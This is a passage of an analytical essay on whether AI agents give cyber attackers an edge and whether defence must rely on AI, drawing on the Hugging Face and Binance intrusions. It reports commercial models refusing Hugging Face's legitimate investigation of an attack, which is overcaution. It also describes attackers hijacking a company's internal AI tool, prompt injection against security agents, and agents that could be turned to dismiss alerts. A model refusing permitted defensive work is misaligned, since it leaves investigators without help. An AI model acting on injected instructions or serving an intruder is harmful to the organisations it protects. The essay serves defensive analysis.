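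This shows that machine speed is not new. It does not fully answer Div, because a worm stops wherever its fixed method fails, while an agent can try something else. That difference matters when attackers look for a way from the first machine to control of the network, which people still mostly do by hand. Hutchins replies on MalwareTech that the usual routes are simple enough for an ordinary script. He believes criminals have not bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough. If he is right, attackers do not need agents to move faster, but criminals who already have agents could still use them for this work. Hutchins looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times between AI and human attackers and found none.

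He also argues that few criminals use agents. In September he called AI-automated attacks extremely rare and the attempts he had seen half-hearted. But Anthropic's report of the same month describes serious attempts by a lone hacker who got into 14 of 42 targets and an extortion group that reached 200 companies through one supplier. In October, 7AI's headline about $50 break-ins at more than 100 companies also suggested serious attempts, though a headline is weak evidence of how much the agents did.

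Hutchins could still be right that such attacks are rare. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and did not estimate what share of all attacks involve agents. On the criminal forums that Sophos monitors, some members were hiring specialists in AI prompts, while others dismissed the technology or worried about losing work to it.

AI-assisted attacks are hard to count because they often look the same to the victim as attacks run by hand. Sophos could prove that AI was used in its case only because the attacker had left the development files on a machine Sophos could examine, and it thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can show. Anthropic sees more, but only when attackers use Claude. If attackers move to open-weight models on their own computers, no AI company will be able to observe them.

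## Whether defence must be left to AI agents

Div's third premise holds for teams that work through alerts one at a time, because they are too slow to stop a typical intruder from spreading. His fourth premise, that only AI agents can keep up, is too strong. Fixed rules can cut off some intruders faster than any agent, and good preventive settings can keep an intruder from reaching other systems. Agents can help most when an intrusion looks like ordinary work, but Div offers little evidence that they handle such cases well.

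### From alert to containment

Div said that 56 minutes pass before an analyst reads an alert and that investigating it takes another 70, for a total of 126 minutes, but he gave no source for these figures. The average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first system to a second, is 29 minutes. If the alert fires as soon as the intruder gets in, the average intruder reaches a second system 27 minutes before anyone reads the alert. Even the half-hour that Div described to theCUBE as a good day is a minute longer than the average breakout time.

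Averages over all alerts may overstate the problem. More than half of these alerts are false alarms, and a team that ranks them will probably read the ones that look most serious sooner. After breakout, the intruder also still has to find something worth stealing or locking. Some intruders do that within minutes, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days inside.

Marcus Hutchins agrees that human teams are losing to attackers, and adds that they were losing before AI. He objects on MalwareTech that faster triage solves only part of the problem, because the intruder keeps moving until someone contains the attack by isolating the machine or locking the account. In many organisations the security operations centre cannot do this alone. It reports an incident, and other departments discuss whether to interrupt a system the business needs. The process can take days.

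In Hutchins's example, an organisation needs 30 minutes to contain an intrusion, so an intruder who breaks out in 29 minutes does so before containment, even if AI triages the alert in milliseconds. The table below uses his 30 minutes and an assumed five minutes for an agent to investigate, in line with Div's claim that agents take minutes where people take hours.

| Arrangement | Time to a verdict | Time to contain | Total |
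|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst investigates, people contain | 126 minutes | 30 minutes | 156 minutes |
| Agent investigates, people contain | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Agent investigates and contains | 5 minutes | Seconds | About 5 minutes |
| Fixed rule contains | None | Seconds | Seconds |

The agent saves two hours, but the defender is still six minutes too late. To act in time, the organisation has to let software cut the intruder off without waiting for approval, and a fixed rule can do that as well as an agent can.

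The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much slow containment can cost. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves' first transactions took almost $400 million. The large transfers alerted Binance, which began to investigate, but the thieves then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and more after that. Binance said it lost valuable time working out how to revoke access during the attack. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that money was still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft. About 94% of the total was stolen after the first transactions, so a rehearsed way of revoking access could have saved a great deal of money even with no faster alert.

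### Rules, prevention and judgement

Hutchins would use fixed rules for alerts that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as credential dumping, in which an intruder copies login secrets from a computer's memory. Most security products that monitor individual computers can respond at once by isolating the machine, and Hutchins would lock the account too. An employee might lose some working time after a false alarm, until someone reconnects the computer, but failing to act could let an intruder take over the company's whole network.

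He would rather make the theft impossible. When a support engineer logs in to an employee's Windows computer remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled form of the engineer's password in memory. An intruder who copies it can often use it to log in to other machines without unscrambling it. If the engineer's account controls the whole network, the intruder can gain that control from one infected laptop.

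Organisations can block this route in several places, using measures that work however fast the attacker is. The Windows feature Credential Guard keeps the scrambled passwords where the intruder cannot read them. Administrators can keep their most powerful accounts off ordinary computers and give each machine a different local administrator password. Firewalls can stop employees' computers from connecting to one another, which they seldom need to do.

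The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports Div. According to noze, which summarises the company's technical report, the agents gained control of several groups of servers through one shared credential that had full administrator rights because of a configuration error. Correct settings would have blocked that step, but the error had been there for years. Large networks contain many such errors, and agents can try far more of them than a person would have the patience for. The report concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". That makes prevention more valuable, but also means some intruders will get past it, and Hutchins himself wants to keep the SOC as a last line of defence.

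Div's best reply is the point, made in February, that most of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware. Software that looks for known malicious files would have nothing to match in those cases. An intruder who has bought a working password can log in like an employee and use the company's own tools. A rule that locks every account logging in from a new country would also lock out employees on business trips. An agent could check the employee's calendar, the device and what the account did next.

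A simple rule can still detect some of these intrusions. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting fake accounts and systems because attackers' agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Employees have no reason to use a fake account, so an attempt to log in to one is strong evidence of an intruder, and a rule can act on it immediately.

Div has partly answered Hutchins on containment, since the customers in 7AI's August article let software act alone where the evidence is unambiguous. A rule could handle many of those cases without an agent. Agents are worth using if they can gather enough evidence to turn an unclear case into a clear one within minutes. A figure for how often they do this correctly would best support Div's fourth premise.

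Hutchins expects defensive agents to struggle because their task is harder. An attacker's agent usually learns at once whether a step worked, and can try again if it did not. A defensive agent has to search much more data, work out where the intruder is and what the intruder has taken, choose a response and check that it worked, all without interrupting legitimate business. In its article on Hugging Face, 7AI agrees that attack has always been easier. Errors can also do more harm in defence, because a defender whose agent wrongly dismisses one alert in a hundred may miss the only one that mattered, whereas an attacker may still get in with an agent that fails nine times in ten.

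### Evidence that defensive AI works

Div's main statistic comes from IBM. In his February article he wrote that breaches cost an average of $3.84 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively, and $5.72 million at those that used neither. The first group also detected and contained breaches 98 days faster. He did not say which year's report he was quoting.

AI may account for some of the $1.88 million difference. But organisations that invest heavily in AI probably also have larger security teams, newer systems and better emergency plans, all of which could make a breach cheaper. Comparing otherwise similar organisations would be more convincing. IBM's category also combines AI with automation, so part of the saving could come from the fixed rules that Hutchins recommends.

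7AI's own figures don't show how many real attacks its agents miss, so a customer can't judge the agents from those figures alone. The agents had completed more than five million investigations by April, which shows that customers use the product. The company also says they reduce false positives, or false alarms, by 95 to 99%. That doesn't establish that they work well, because software that dismissed every alert would remove all the false alarms but miss every attack.

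Div describes a better test in the August article. Customers' senior analysts repeated the agents' investigations step by step, looking for mistakes, and for weeks found none. The article doesn't give the number of investigations checked or how many involved real attacks. It also quotes Greg Brockman as saying that AI triages almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before people see them. OpenAI evidently trusts AI with the first look, but the quote doesn't include how often the AI is right.

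Hugging Face's experience is more informative, because the company used AI to defend itself against AI agents. Hugging Face said that a language model sorted its security warnings and that links between several of them revealed the intrusion. Its agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually take days. 7AI's article is therefore wrong to say that there was "no AI on the defensive side".

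The AI did not stop the attack quickly, though. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings, but the system did not rate them as serious enough or connect them during the attack. Hugging Face's two accounts are consistent if the system connected the warnings late. The attacking agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion ended after the security team cut off network access. This was AI against AI in that both sides used it, but the defenders' agents mainly helped to find and reconstruct the attack, and people contained it.

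### The parity window

Div wrote in February that AI had arrived "at the same moment for everyone". He contrasted this with the Russian hacking group Turla, which used its spying software from at least 2008 until researchers exposed it in 2014. But he told theCUBE that attackers would be "the first one to use it". Both statements can be true if attackers and defenders can get AI at the same time but attackers adopt it sooner.

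In his August article, Div wrote that attackers can gamble on AI while defenders have to trust it. An attacker can release agents and keep whatever works, but a security team has to answer for every conclusion its agents reach, so it spends weeks checking the agents first. If he is right, equal access to AI favours attackers until defenders finish their checks, and "parity" is a misleading name for that period.

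Access to the strongest models has not been equal either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a group of about 40 technology companies for defensive work. Div welcomed this as a head start for defenders. It was one, but it lasted less than five months if GLM-5.3 counts as comparable. Most organisations were outside the group and benefited mainly when its members fixed software that those organisations also used. Such fixes help prevent attacks more than they help a SOC handle the alerts in its queue. Hutchins suspects that AI is now better at attack than at the rest of defence because AI companies have concentrated on finding flaws.

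Safeguards can also give attackers an advantage. When Hugging Face's team tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial models, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Fortune identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI had relaxed the attacking agents' safeguards for the test, so they did not have this problem.

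The team switched to running GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. McKerchar noted the irony that people had expected attackers to use open-weight models and defenders to use closed ones. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The spread of open-weight models, which Div treats as a deadline, also helps defenders who prepare this way.

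### When attackers use the defender's AI

A security agent that can search a company's systems and lock its accounts would be valuable to an intruder who gained control of it. The Binance theft is a warning of this risk, although from what Binance has said, the AI involved was not a security agent.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance found the malware and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they invited another engineer to interviews at a company that did not exist, and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

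Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the attackers' use of Binance's own AI was the only new element of the hack. The other steps needed no AI, and neither does Segal's remedy, which is for engineers to run code from strangers on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Binance has since tightened its controls on devices and wallets, but has also expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behaviour.

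Security agents are also vulnerable because they have to read material that attackers wrote. A phishing email or a file could contain hidden instructions for the agent, which is known as prompt injection. Evidence can also be misleading without anyone intending it. SANS reports that Hugging Face's investigators had to sort through events full of the attacking agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware.

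Div told theCUBE that 7AI's agent "cannot go wrong", because fixed limits control what it can do and a full record shows each query and its answer. According to 7AI's article on Hugging Face, each agent also has a narrow job and people supervise the work. These precautions are sensible, but an agent could still go wrong. If it had permission to lock accounts, it could lock out the security team during an attack. Even without that permission, it could dismiss the alerts that would expose the intruder, since dismissing alerts is part of its normal work.

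The record helps only if someone reads it in time. At Binance, a reviewer would have had nine days between the misuse of the AI tool and the theft. But the attackers removed traces of their first break-in, so a company would have to keep such a record where an intruder could not change it.

How closely people should supervise an agent depends on whether they can undo its mistakes. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop or locks an account, a person on the loop can reverse it within minutes, and waiting for approval could give an intruder time to spread. Wiping a server by mistake, however, may destroy data for good. Once the server is off the network, the organisation has time to wait for a person in the loop to approve the wipe.
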